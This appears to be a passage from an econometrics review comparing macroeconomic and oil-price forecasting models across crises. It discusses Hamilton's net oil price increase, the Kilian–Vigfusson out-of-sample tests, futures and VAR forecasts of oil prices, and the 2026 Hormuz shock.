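Neural networks are a more flexible way to allow for nonlinearity. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, applied them to monthly industrial production and unemployment in eleven countries. Their model adds a number of S-shaped curves to a linear autoregression:

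$$y_t = \beta_0' z_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\beta_j}{1 + \exp(\gamma_j' z_t)} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ contains a constant and recent values of the series. With enough curves, the sum can approximate almost any relationship as closely as one likes. A network of this type had won an earlier comparison of machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series, so it was a serious candidate. Kock and Teräsvirta reasoned that flexible models which adapt quickly should have an advantage when production collapses and then recovers.

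But a neural network can learn a curve only over the range of its data. Each S-shaped term flattens out at extreme values, so when the latest figures are far outside their past range, the terms add only a constant and the forecast tends to become linear again. Kock and Teräsvirta think it is generally impossible to forecast a crisis well in advance unless the data contain earlier crises of the same kind.

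Flexible models also sometimes produce extreme forecasts. Researchers often use an "insanity filter", which replaces any forecast of an unprecedented change with a more ordinary one. This is sensible in a calm decade, but unprecedented changes did happen in late 2008, and a filter could have discarded the few forecasts of them. Ferrara and colleagues decided against using one for this reason.

Machine-learning methods with many predictors have produced more favourable results. Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reported in 2022 that nonlinear methods improved macroeconomic forecasts, and that the gains tended to occur during periods of high uncertainty, financial stress and collapsing housing bubbles. Their models could combine many economic and financial series, whereas the nonlinear autoregressions had only one series each and so couldn't capture a nonlinear effect of credit on output.

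Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, forecast the returns of six exchange-traded funds covering US shares in general, technology, fossil fuels, renewable energy and utilities. They fit a vector autoregression that allows for frequent extreme returns, then train a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order, to predict what the autoregression leaves unexplained. This combination was more accurate than ordinary vector autoregressions and machine learning alone, and its advantage was larger during the COVID-19 crisis and the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

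The combination was more accurate over the whole comparison, so Gnandi and colleagues report a wider lead under stress rather than a change in ranking. They also worked in 2026 with a method assembled after both shocks, so their result has the same hindsight problem as the results from the frictions models.

Even within one crisis, which model forecasts best can depend on the quarter. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) compares vector autoregressions with and without common factors from 2008 to 2009, in models where the size of the shocks can itself affect the economy. For some groups of variables, the versions with factors regained their accuracy sooner than the version without them. The best kind of factor model varied by series and horizon. An average over 2007–2009 combines the months before the collapse, the collapse itself and the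 recovery, so two models with the same average may have been accurate at different times.

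## Oil prices as a predictor of US growth, 1990–2011

The price of oil doubled in 2007 and 2008, adding an oil shock to the banking crisis. James Hamilton (2009), in *Nonlinearities and the Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Prices*, found that oil prices had risen sharply before every US recession since the Second World War except that of 1960–61, or 10 of the 11.

The count omits oil price rises that were not followed by a recession, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate the risk of recession. A better test is whether adding the oil price to an autoregression makes growth forecasts more accurate, and whether it does so only when oil is unusually expensive.

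### Net oil price increases

Hamilton argued in 2003 that the oil price matters for US growth only when it exceeds its highest level of the past three years. On this view, a rise that merely makes up for an earlier fall does no damage, and a fall does no good. If $X_t$ is the logarithm of the oil price in quarter t, the *net oil price increase* is

$$x_t^{+} = \max\{0,\; X_t - \max(X_{t-1}, \dots, X_{t-12})\}$$

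If the three-year peak is $80, a rise to $100 counts as ln(100/80), or about 0.22, while a rise from $50 to $70 counts as zero. A symmetric version, the *net oil price change*, also counts falls below the three-year low. If that low is $40, a fall to $30 counts as ln(30/40), or about −0.29. Any price between the low and the peak counts as zero.

The direct cost of higher oil prices is fairly small. Hamilton calculates that the United States used 7.1 billion barrels of petroleum products in 2009, worth about 4% of GDP at $80 a barrel. If the price rises by 25% and people keep buying the same amount, they have about 1% of GDP less to spend on other things. The effect is symmetric, because an equal fall in the price would leave them with that much more to spend.

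Hamilton attributes larger and lopsided effects to workers and factories that can't easily switch to making something else. When fuel becomes expensive, people buy fewer large cars, leaving the workers and plants that produce them idle. Uncertainty about future fuel prices may also lead people to postpone big purchases. The three-year peak is harder to justify. Hamilton suggests that consumers may react when prices pass a threshold, but Lutz Kilian, an economist who has long disagreed with Hamilton about oil, points out that no theoretical model explains such thresholds.

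Hamilton's 2003 equation, estimated on data from 1949 to 2001, is

$$\begin{aligned} y_t = {} & 0.98 + 0.22\,y_{t-1} + 0.10\,y_{t-2} - 0.08\,y_{t-3} - 0.15\,y_{t-4} \\ & - 0.024\,x^{+}_{t-1} - 0.021\,x^{+}_{t-2} - 0.018\,x^{+}_{t-3} - 0.042\,x^{+}_{t-4} \end{aligned}$$

where y is quarterly GDP growth and both variables are in per cent. The rise from $80 to $100 enters as 22.3. Working it through the equation leaves GDP about 2.8% lower after four quarters than it would otherwise have been, nearly three times the direct loss of spending power.

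### More than a hundred oil models

Kilian and Robert Vigfusson tested this idea against many alternatives in a study circulated in 2012 and published in 2013. They compared more than a hundred specifications with an AR(4) for forecasting the cumulative growth of US GDP over one to eight quarters. Their data start in 1974, because until 1973 the US oil price moved only in occasional steps, which standard time-series methods can't handle. They estimated the models recursively on revised data. The first estimation sample ends in early 1990, just before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the forecasts run to the end of 2011.

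A forecast of growth a year ahead also depends on what oil prices do during that year, so each model needs a second equation for the oil price. Putting the average predicted price into the formula for net increases would give the wrong answer. If oil is at its three-year peak and is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, the average change is zero, but the average net increase is 5%. Kilian and Vigfusson therefore simulated 10,000 paths for each forecast and averaged the resulting growth rates.

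These are the MSFEs relative to the AR(4), using the inflation-adjusted price of imported oil and assuming that US growth doesn't affect that price:

| Oil measure in the growth equation | One quarter | Four quarters | Eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage change | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All increases, no decreases | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Net increase over one year | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
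| Net increase over three years | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Net change over three years | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Three-year net increases and decreases, weighted separately | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The linear models, which use the plain percentage change in oil prices, were up to 10% less accurate than the AR(4) at short horizons and at best 6% or 7% more accurate at longer ones. They failed to forecast any of the three recessions in the period. Poor oil price forecasts weren't the main reason, since giving the linear model the actual future oil prices hardly helped.

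Hamilton's three-year net increase did much better. One year ahead, it cut the MSFE by 19% with the inflation-adjusted oil price and by 26% with the nominal price. One quarter ahead, it cut the MSFE by 7% with the inflation-adjusted price but raised it by 2% with the nominal price.

A symmetric version of Hamilton's measure, which counts price falls as well as increases, forecast even better than the original, and giving increases and decreases different weights made the forecasts worse. Any benefit from Hamilton's measure therefore came from comparing oil prices with those of the past three years, not from ignoring price falls. Simpler nonlinear models also forecast poorly. A year ahead, a model that responded only to large price increases had a mean squared forecast error about 50% higher than the benchmark's. Another, which weighted oil prices by oil's share in GDP, predicted that GDP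 would grow by 7.4% over the four quarters to the end of 2009, but it fell by about 0.5%.

Kilian and Vigfusson didn't calculate p-values for any of these gains, since a model can pass the usual tests for nested models without being more accurate. They base their case on the size of the gains and how consistent they are across samples.

### Stopping the evaluation in 2007

The gains from Hamilton's measure did not hold up. When Kilian and Vigfusson ended the evaluation in the last quarter of 2007, the net-increase model was less accurate than the AR(4) with every oil price series they tried. This table gives its relative MSFE one year ahead for four of the ten series, alongside the symmetric model's:

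| Oil price series | Net increase, to 2011 | Net increase, to 2007 | Net change, to 2011 | Net change, to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported oil, inflation-adjusted | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| All oil bought by refiners, inflation-adjusted | 0.92 | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| West Texas Intermediate, in dollars | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Producer price index for crude oil, in dollars | 0.84 | 1.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

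Hamilton used the last series in 2003. With that series, adding four more years of data takes the net-increase model from 78% less accurate than the benchmark to 16% more accurate.

The individual forecasts show where the change came from. These are growth rates over four quarters, in per cent, forecast a year earlier with the inflation-adjusted price of imported oil:

| Four quarters to | Actual | Linear oil model | Net increase | Net change |
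|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 1991 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Q3 1991 | −0.3 | 2.3 | −4.3 | 1.2 |
| Q3 2001 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2006 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 0.7 |
| Q2 2009 | −5.2 | 2.1 | −4.1 | −0.4 |

The net-increase model missed the start of the 1990–91 recession because forecasters in early 1990 did not know that Iraq would invade Kuwait. It then greatly overpredicted the recession's depth. Its forecasts were close in 2001. It correctly forecast a serious recession in 2008, but it had also forecast one in 2005 and 2006, when none occurred.

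The net-increase model has a lower total squared error than the AR(4) only because of its eight forecasts for 2008 and 2009, which overlap and cover a single recession. Its squared errors for those two years sum to 49, against about 220 for the AR(4). Over the 68 forecasts for 1991–2007, they sum to 229, against roughly 135. Kilian and Vigfusson doubt that any forecaster would still have trusted the model by the end of 2007.

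They also find the model's success in 2008 too good to believe. It attributed nearly all of the fall in output to the earlier rise in the oil price. As Kilian notes, that would mean the financial crisis played no role in the recession.

The symmetric model forecast roughly zero growth when normal growth was about 2.5% and actual growth was −5%, so it anticipated about a third of the 2008 decline. Kilian and Vigfusson thought even this might be too much, because the same model had forecast booms in the 1990s that didn't occur and had underpredicted growth in 2005–2006. When they halved its oil coefficients, the forecasts for 1992–2007 became more reasonable and the share of the 2008 decline it anticipated fell to about 15%. The halving was ad hoc, as they acknowledge, but it shows how much the one-third figure depends on the exact coefficients.

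The symmetric model looks more reliable because it still beats the AR(4) benchmark when the evaluation stops in 2007, by 2% to 17% one year ahead, depending on the oil price used. For imported oil, however, this gain came entirely from 1991 in the published forecasts. The model's squared errors for that year's four forecasts were about 13 lower than the AR(4)'s, and over the next sixteen years the two were equally accurate. The model therefore beat the benchmark in two recessions that each coincided with an oil price spike, and matched it the rest of the time.

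### How overfitting survives an out-of-sample test

Overfitting means that a model's coefficients reflect chance patterns in the data as well as lasting relationships. Out-of-sample forecasts are supposed to expose it, because chance patterns in the old data shouldn't help predict new data. This test works well when there are many separate events to forecast, but much less well when one event dominates the measure of accuracy.

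The accident here was probably the recession of 1990–91. Kilian and Vigfusson explain that fitting the models to it by least squares produced large oil coefficients, so the models later forecast a slump whenever oil reached a new high. A model that keeps forecasting slumps will eventually be right, and that one success greatly improves its measured accuracy because the errors are squared.

Suppose growth is normally 2.5% and drops to −5% in a slump. The benchmark always forecasts 2.5%. A rival model forecasts −0.5% after each new high in the oil price and 2.5% otherwise. Compared with the benchmark, each false alarm (a −0.5% forecast when growth is normal) adds 3² = 9 to the rival's total squared error. An alarm that happens to coincide with a slump reduces that total by 7.5² − 4.5² = 36, so the rival has the lower MSFE even if three of its four alarms are false.

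If oil had nothing to do with slumps, and slumps struck at random in one year out of ten, the chance that at least one of four alarms coincided with a slump would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A worthless alarm would therefore have about a one in three chance of beating the benchmark in a sample like this, although on average it would make the forecasts worse. Estimating the coefficients on earlier data would not prevent this, because the chance match occurs in the evaluation period.

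Economists also chose the models knowing about 2008. This hindsight matters little for the net increase, which Hamilton had proposed in 2003, but more for the symmetric version, which Kilian and Vigfusson picked in 2012 from a large set of alternatives.

### Hamilton's defence

Before the 2012 study, Hamilton replied to earlier work in which Kilian and Vigfusson found little evidence of nonlinearity. That work used a shorter sample than Hamilton's, a different oil price, an adjustment for inflation and more lags. Hamilton changed one choice at a time and showed that each weakened the evidence of nonlinearity. The p-value for the hypothesis that only linear oil terms matter was 0.002 in the original 1949–2001 data and 0.013 with the same equation in 1974–2007 data. A test for a change in the net-increase coefficients after 2001 found no change (p = 0.28), so the evidence was probably weaker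 in the shorter sample because it held less information, not because the relationship was different.

An equation estimated from 1949 is less likely to overfit the 1990–91 recession than one estimated on a short sample, because it covers many more recessions. But most of the extra recessions came before 1973, when the oil price moved only in steps, so the main predictor behaved quite differently for half of the longer sample.

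Hamilton also compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts from mid-1990 to early 2010. The mean squared forecast error was 0.34 for an autoregression, 0.39 with linear oil terms added, and 0.29 with net oil price increases alone, 15% below the autoregression. The sample includes 2008 and 2009, and Hamilton gave no separate figure for the years before 2008.

Another comparison used coefficients that nobody could have fitted to the crisis. Hamilton took the 2003 equation exactly as published and forecast growth from early 2008 to early 2010. Its MSFE was 0.32, against 0.42 for a net-increase model with Kilian and Vigfusson's own choices and coefficients estimated up to 2007, and 0.95 for the same model without net increases. (Hamilton describes 0.32 as a 76% improvement on 0.42, but it is 76% of it, so the improvement is 24%.)

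Because Hamilton used published coefficients, the 2008 forecasts can't have been good only because someone tuned the equation afterwards. They could still have been good by coincidence, since all nine quarters belong to the same episode. The equation's estimation sample ended in 2001, so Hamilton could have started the test six years earlier and included 2005 and 2006, when Kilian and Vigfusson's version of the model produced its worst false alarm.

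### Forecasts with the data available at the time

Hamilton cited a study by Amelie Carlton and an early draft of Ravazzolo and Rothman's *Oil and US GDP* (2012) as confirming that nonlinear oil models improve forecasts in real time. Carlton found that oil prices helped to predict growth in part of the 2000s, and suggested that they could help policymakers recognize a downturn sooner because they are available immediately. But the study covered only a few years, and Ravazzolo and Rothman object that it combined oil prices from before and after 1973.

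Their own study used estimation data starting in the mid-1970s and covered forecasts for 1990–2009. They used GDP figures as first published and measured the oil price by what refiners paid. In the 2012 version, the net-increase model was less accurate than an AR(4) in every real-time comparison. Over the full period, its relative MSFE was 1.29 for the current quarter and 1.21 four quarters ahead. They used the one-year net increase, which also forecast poorly for Kilian and Vigfusson, but report that a three-year version didn't change their conclusions.

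Their results for plain percentage changes in the dollar price of oil look contradictory. Four quarters ahead, the relative MSFE was 1.07, so the oil model was less accurate than the benchmark, yet the test strongly rejected the hypothesis that oil was useless (p = 0.004). The test, by Todd Clark and Kenneth West, adds the squared gap between the two forecasts back to the loss differential:

$$(e_1^2 - e_2^2) + (e_1 - e_2)^2 = 2\,(e_1^2 - e_1 e_2)$$

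where $e_1$ is the benchmark's error and $e_2$ the oil model's. The right-hand side is twice the quantity in the encompassing tests of the term spread, which a less accurate forecast can also pass.

Oil prices can act as a stand-in for world demand, because a booming world economy raises them. This accounts for some of the information they carry about US growth. When Ravazzolo and Rothman added Kilian's index of world economic activity, which is built from shipping costs, to both the benchmark and the oil models, much of the evidence that oil prices help predict growth disappeared.

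Data revisions had little effect on the average results but reversed the pattern over time. Ravazzolo and Rothman applied the fluctuation test to forecasts four quarters ahead, in windows of about ten years. With revised data, the predictive value of net increases rose almost steadily and was significant in windows centred from 1999 onwards. With real-time data, it fell almost steadily and was significant only in windows centred before 1998. Kilian and Vigfusson used revised data and thought this unlikely to matter because the averages were similar, but their 2007 check examines the kind of result that revisions affect most.

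*Oil-Price Density Forecasts of U.S. GDP* (Ravazzolo and Rothman, 2015) extended the forecasts to 2012 and evaluated whole probability distributions. It also let the size of shocks (volatility) change over time. The oil models gave better distributions than an AR(4) with constant volatility, but most of the improvement came from the changing volatility. For point forecasts of the current quarter, the AR(4) beat all of the oil models.

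The ranking of the distributions changed in recessions, in favour of the benchmark AR(4). For the current quarter, the AR(4) improved relative to the other models in 1990–91 and 2007–2009, while the others did better between those recessions and afterwards. The extra width of the constant-volatility distributions probably helped in the recessions, as with the GDP nowcasts for the end of 2008.

They also used the forecasts to measure the risk of recession, squaring each possible fall in GDP and weighting it by its probability. The model with the inflation-adjusted oil price gave the earliest strong warning of the 2008 recession. In real-time data, it gave another strong warning in 2011, but no recession followed.

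### An oil shock and a banking crisis at once

Even if the oil model's advantage in 2008 was real, it could have belonged to an oil regime or to a crisis regime. Let $O_t$ be 1 when oil is at a new three-year high and $C_t$ be 1 during a banking crisis, and write the loss differential as

$$d_t = a + b\,O_t + c\,C_t + u_t$$

If both indicators are 1 in the same quarters and 0 in all the others, we can estimate only the sum b + c, not b and c separately. The differentials would be the same whether the oil model was more accurate because oil matters or because it happened to be pessimistic when the banks failed. More quarters from the same episode wouldn't separate the two explanations.

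New highs in oil prices without a banking crisis provide separate evidence on b, and it is mostly unfavourable. Over the six year-ahead forecasts for the second half of 2005 and all of 2006, the net-increase model's squared errors total 76, against about 1 for the AR(4). The model also forecast a marked slowdown in 1997, when growth exceeded 4%. It did better than the AR(4) over the last three quarters of 2001, with squared errors totalling about 5 against 22, but technology shares had collapsed at the same time, so that recession had another obvious cause.

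Taken at face value, these figures imply that b is negative and c is large, and that the oil model's gain in 2008 was due to the crisis. However, the equation is additive, so it leaves out any interaction between the two effects. Expensive oil might do more harm when households and banks are already in trouble, in which case 2005–2006 would be a poor guide to 2008. Testing that would require several banking crises with high oil prices and several without, and the sample has only one crisis.

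Highs in the oil price can also have different causes. When world demand pushes up the price, the same demand may support US exports and growth, while a war that cuts off supply has no such benefit. A model that uses only the price treats both cases alike. Kilian and Vigfusson mention changes in the mix of demand and supply shocks as a possible reason why simple oil models forecast badly.

The choice of model also affects how historians explain past recessions. Kilian and Vigfusson (2014), in *The Role of Oil Price Shocks in Causing U.S. Recessions*, measured the effect of every net oil price increase since the mid-1970s and found that oil shocks had much larger effects over two years in the net-increase model than in the linear one. The larger estimates for 2008 therefore come from a model that, until that year, forecast less accurately than a simple autoregression.

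### Later oil shocks

The large fall in oil prices in 2014–2016, the rise after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the Iran war of 2026 could be used to distinguish between the competing models. The 2014–2016 fall would not have changed the net-increase model's forecasts, while the symmetric model should have forecast faster growth, much as it did after the 1998 fall, when its forecast was two points too high. In 2022, new highs should have led both models to forecast weaker growth. The United States had neither a boom after the first episode nor an official recession after the second, which is mild evidence against both models. But a proper re-test would require estimating forecasts in the same way as before and comparing their errors with the AR(4)'s.

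Later research has tended to examine how oil affects growth rather than whether oil models forecast better. Charfeddine, Klein and Walther (2018), in *Oil Price Changes and U.S. Real GDP Growth*, combined quarterly GDP with more frequent oil price data and found that price decreases also affect growth, which fits the symmetric measure better than Hamilton's. They also found that the relationship changed permanently with the "Great Moderation", the decline in US economic volatility from the mid-1980s. If so, coefficients that depend heavily on data from the 1970s may be misleading for later decades.

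A supply disruption caused the 2026 shock, and there was no banking crisis. By mid-April, Brent crude had risen from under $60 a barrel to as much as $112, according to the Washington Examiner's *Oil red alert* (2026). Only part of this rise counts as a net increase, because Brent had traded above $90 in September 2023. Measured from $90, the net increase is 0.22, as in the opening example, and Hamilton's 2003 coefficients would again imply GDP about 2.8% lower after a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because the equation uses quarterly prices and $112 was a brief high.

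Using a structural model, economists at the Chicago Fed estimated a smaller effect, with growth reduced by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points in 2026 and a slight rebound in 2027. In *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*, Kilian, Plante and Richter calculated that such a disruption now affects US growth only one-twentieth as much as it would have in 1980. Axios' *Why the Iran oil shock hasn't walloped U.S. growth* (2026) gives two main reasons. The country now exports more oil than it imports, so producers gain some of what consumers lose, and the economy uses energy more efficiently.

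These estimates come from models of the economy and don't show which forecasting equation is more accurate. But if the response has shrunk that much, a net-increase model estimated on data since 1974 will forecast too large a slump, even if its coefficients were right for most of that period.

The consultancy RSM, in its *U.S. midyear economic update* (2026), put US growth at an annual rate of 1.5% in the first half of the year. It is too early to judge Hamilton's equation by this figure, because the equation's largest coefficient applies after four quarters. Randall (2026), in *North America largely shielded as Hormuz shock reshapes global outlook*, reports that the rating agency S&P expected growth to stay near 2% because investment in artificial intelligence was offsetting the energy shock. The 2008 banking crisis may have made a pessimistic oil model look better than it was. The investment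 boom in 2026 could have the opposite effect by hiding damage from the oil shock.

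## Forecasts of the oil price itself, up to the 2026 Hormuz shock

Forecasters who use oil to predict growth or inflation also need a forecast of the oil price. The simplest forecast, called *no change*, uses today's price for every later date. Others come from futures markets, statistical models, government agencies and surveys of professionals. Several of these have been more accurate than the no-change forecast in some years and less accurate in others.

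### How the forecasts work, and what they miss when supply is cut

A *futures contract* fixes today the price of oil for delivery on a later date. Many central banks use that price as their forecast. To forecast the inflation-adjusted price, researchers usually calculate

$$\hat R_{t+h} = R_t\,(1 + f_t^{h} - s_t - \pi_t^{h})$$

where $R_t$ is today's inflation-adjusted price, $f_t^h$ the logarithm of the futures price for delivery in h months, $s_t$ the logarithm of today's market price and $\pi_t^h$ expected inflation. If oil costs $100 today and $85 for delivery in a year, and expected inflation is 2%, the forecast is about $82 in today's money.

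A sudden loss of supply makes oil for immediate delivery scarce, so it usually costs more than oil for delivery in a year. Futures prices then imply that the oil price will fall, while the no-change forecast keeps it at its new level. Which is more accurate depends mainly on how long the disruption lasts. Futures prices also include a premium for risk. A *risk-adjusted* futures forecast corrects for this premium with a measure of how busy US factories are, but a premium caused by war need not follow the US business cycle.

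The best-known statistical model is a vector autoregression (VAR) of the world oil market. It uses the past year's monthly values of the oil price, world oil production, oil inventories and an index of world economic activity. A supply cut affects its forecasts, but production figures arrive late, and the model's coefficients are estimated mostly from data on much smaller cuts.

A simpler method uses the prices of other industrial raw materials. If they rose by 10% over the past six months, it forecasts that oil will rise by 10% over the next six, less expected inflation. This works when a booming world economy pushes up all commodity prices together. If a war stops oil tankers but doesn't change metal prices, the method forecasts almost no change in the oil price. Other models use the gap between the prices of gasoline and crude oil, since strong demand for fuel should eventually raise the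 price of crude. *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2013) warns that supply shocks can temporarily break this link.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes monthly forecasts that have traditionally relied heavily on judgment. Its staff can account for a closed shipping route immediately, but they have to guess when it will reopen. Surveys average the forecasts of many private firms, which face the same problem.

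### Futures and surveys before and after 2008

*Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson 2011; final version 2013) compared these forecasts for the dollar price of West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude, from 1991 to 2009. Futures prices had slightly lower MSFEs than the no-change forecast at every horizon up to a year. The largest gain, a relative MSFE of 0.94 at twelve months, was not statistically significant. With daily data starting in 1986, the ratio was 0.93 and the gain was significant.

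That gain depended on where the sample ended. When Alquist and colleagues dropped the data after March 2008, the twelve-month futures forecast became less accurate than the no-change forecast. Until the late 1990s, however, one-year futures had been much more accurate than no change. At horizons of two to seven years, futures were less accurate than no change throughout. For the most heavily traded contracts between 1998 and 2010, the relative MSFE was 0.91 one year ahead, 1.01 two years ahead and 1.27 three years ahead.

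Alquist and Kilian (2010) found that survey forecasts were much less accurate than the no-change forecast between 1991 and early 2007, and this was still true with data through the end of 2008. With data through the end of 2009, the twelve-month survey forecasts had a lower MSFE than the no-change forecast over the whole period, though not significantly. The oil price had collapsed in the second half of 2008, and the professional forecasters correctly predicted that it would recover but got the timing wrong.

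Futures and surveys probably gained accuracy relative to the no-change forecast because, after an extreme move, both tend to predict a partial return to normal. That makes them more accurate if the price does return, but less accurate if it keeps moving in the same direction. The 2008–2009 evidence covers only one collapse and recovery, however, and Alquist and colleagues consider even fifteen years of data too short to judge futures.

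They found clear success at short horizons only with the method based on other raw materials, which cut the mean squared forecast error by up to 22% three months ahead. They attribute this to strong world demand for all industrial commodities in those years, and expect smaller gains when something else drives the oil price.

### The ranking in three periods

Manescu and Van Robays (2016), in *Forecasting the Brent Oil Price*, a study that the European Central Bank first issued in 2014, examined changes in the ranking directly. They forecast the inflation-adjusted price of Brent, the North Sea crude that serves as a world benchmark, from 1995 to mid-2015. They used data available at the time and divided the years into a fairly stable period, a steady rise and a period of large swings. These are MSFEs relative to no change, four quarters ahead:

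| Forecast | 1995–2001 | 2002–2007 | 2008–2015 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Risk-adjusted futures | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Other raw materials | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| VAR | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| VAR with Bayesian shrinkage | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Structural (DSGE) model | 2.36 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The raw materials method was the most accurate of the six in 2002–2007 but less accurate than the no-change forecast in the other two periods. Futures gave the worst forecasts in 2002–2007, when the price kept rising above what the market had expected, and some of the best afterwards. The structural model, which treats Saudi Arabia as a dominant producer facing many small competitors, forecast very poorly in the 1990s but well after that. Only the Bayesian VAR beat the no-change forecast in all three periods, by just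 2% to 5%.

The last column mostly reflects the years from 2008. Futures were less accurate than the no-change forecast in two of the three periods but 10% more accurate over all years. The ratios in the table imply that about 85% of the no-change forecast's total squared error came from 2008–2015, little more than a third of the quarters. Oil was expensive and volatile in those years, and a 10% miss at $120 adds nine times as much squared error as a 10% miss at $40.

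Manescu and Van Robays call their choice of periods arbitrary and report no significance tests for the differences, because standard tests don't suit data that agencies later revise. Each period contains only a few independent year-ahead forecasts. The structural model also had a small advantage, because its coefficients were estimated partly on data from the years it was forecasting. The reversals for futures and raw materials are large, but they come from just one price rise and one turbulent period.

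### Official forecasts and the age of the benchmark

Baumeister and Kilian compared EIA's quarterly forecasts with no change from 1991 to 2012, and found that the result depended on exactly how they set up the comparison. These are the relative MSFEs:

| Comparison | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| EIA forecast against the latest monthly price | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| EIA forecast issued a month later, same benchmark | 1.00 | 0.96 |
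| EIA forecast against EIA's own estimate for the current quarter | 0.93 | 0.95 |

EIA's one-quarter-ahead forecasts were either 62% less accurate or 7% more accurate than a no-change forecast, depending on which no-change benchmark was used, although the quarters and the EIA forecasts were the same. The benchmark in the last row is the average price over the current quarter, so it is partly out of date. Alquist and colleagues used that benchmark when they reported that EIA's one-quarter forecast beat no change. In the second row, EIA had up to a month more information than the no-change forecast.

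These differences are larger than most of the changes between regimes in this literature. During a crisis the oil price can move by a fifth in a week, so comparing an agency's forecast with a market price or a model's forecast requires closely matched dates.

### Combining the forecasts

If no method is consistently the most accurate, a forecaster can average several. Baumeister and Kilian gave equal weight to six: a no-change forecast, futures, the VAR, a model based on the prices of other raw materials, and two models based on the price of refined products. For the price that US refiners pay for imported oil, the average was 4% to 9% more accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon up to 18 months between 1992 and 2012.

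They also tried weighting each method by its recent accuracy, which should help if the ranking changes with conditions:

| Horizon | Equal weights | Weights based on the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| 12 months | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| 18 months | 0.962 | 1.023 |
| 24 months | 0.992 | 1.043 |

Equal weights did best at all four horizons because forecasts can only be scored after a delay, which is also a problem for the prediction pools. Reliable data take about six months to arrive, so changing weights for an 18-month forecast reflect which methods were good two years ago. Manescu and Van Robays also found that equal weights gave the best point forecasts, but that changing weights did better for whole probability distributions, with a score about 27% better three quarters ahead.

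Their own combination averages futures, risk-adjusted futures, the Bayesian VAR and the structural model. Four quarters ahead, its MSFE relative to the no-change forecast was 1.00 in the first period, 0.85 in the second and 0.83 in the third. One quarter ahead, it was less accurate than no change in all three periods. They picked the four methods by comparing results over the same twenty years, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. This is less of a problem for Baumeister and Kilian's six-way average, though they too chose methods that had already beaten no change in much the same data. Baumeister and Kilian's sample ended in September 2012 and left out Brent. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) repeated the exercise with Brent and data to 2017 and confirmed the main findings.

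Averaging forecasts cancels some of the errors that differ between methods, but a surprise cut in supply adds much the same error to every forecast. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors and an MSFE of 1 each, so that their average has an MSFE of 0.5. If a war then adds 5 to both errors, each forecast has an MSFE of 26 and their average has an MSFE of 25.5. Averaging now reduces the MSFE by about 2%, compared with 50% before the war.

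### Supply disruptions and demand-driven moves

None of these studies compares a large supply disruption with a change in demand. Their evaluation periods all end before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and most begin after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Alquist and colleagues' daily futures data cover the invasion of Kuwait, but their overall results were much the same without the early years. The studies' findings for turbulent years therefore come mostly from episodes such as the boom of 2003–2008, which Baumeister and Kilian attribute to a growing world economy, and the plunge in demand that followed.

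A VAR seems a natural choice for those moves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Forecasting oil prices* cites Kilian's view that VARs work best during large, predictable movements, such as those of 2008–2009 and 2014–2015, and at horizons of up to six months. It also cites a finding that more than half of the fall in the oil price after June 2014 was predictable at the time.

Manescu and Van Robays, by contrast, found that the VARs made large errors at short horizons when Brent fell from mid-2014. Only the two futures methods beat a no-change forecast of that fall three quarters ahead. Both findings could be right, since a model can predict half of a decline from one starting date and still do poorly over all the forecasts made before and during it. The fall is hard to classify purely as a demand shock, because US shale output was growing fast at the time.

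### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In late February 2026, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On March 9 Brent stood at $94 a barrel, about 50% higher than at the start of the year, according to EIA (2026). By April, Gulf producers had shut in 10.5 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world output. The monthly averages follow from the prices and changes given in EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and its earlier issues:

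| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent, dollars a barrel | 103 | 117 | 107 | 85 | 84 | 91 | 114 | 124 |

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on June 18 to end the conflict, and by July 2 Brent had fallen to $69, close to its level before the closure. Attacks on tankers then resumed, and the price rose for three months in a row before dropping below $100 again on November 4.

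*Oil and Gas Industry Expected Surplus* (Schoeneman, 2026) recounts that, before the war, the industry had expected a surplus of oil in 2026. In July, Petroleum Economist reported that worries about a glut had returned, replacing the panic over running out. In August, the International Energy Agency still expected the market to return to surplus towards the end of the year. In September, it forecast that stocks would keep falling and raised its estimate of the average shortfall for 2026 from 1.3 to 1.7 million barrels a day. Econbrowser's *Prospects for Oil Prices* (2026) pointed out that prices were nevertheless falling at the time, and suggested that they might be revised as the extent of the Hormuz closure became clearer.

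EIA's November figures similarly show world production exceeding consumption by 1.9 million barrels a day in 2025 and falling short by 0.7 million in 2026. The agency expects a surplus of 4 million in 2027.

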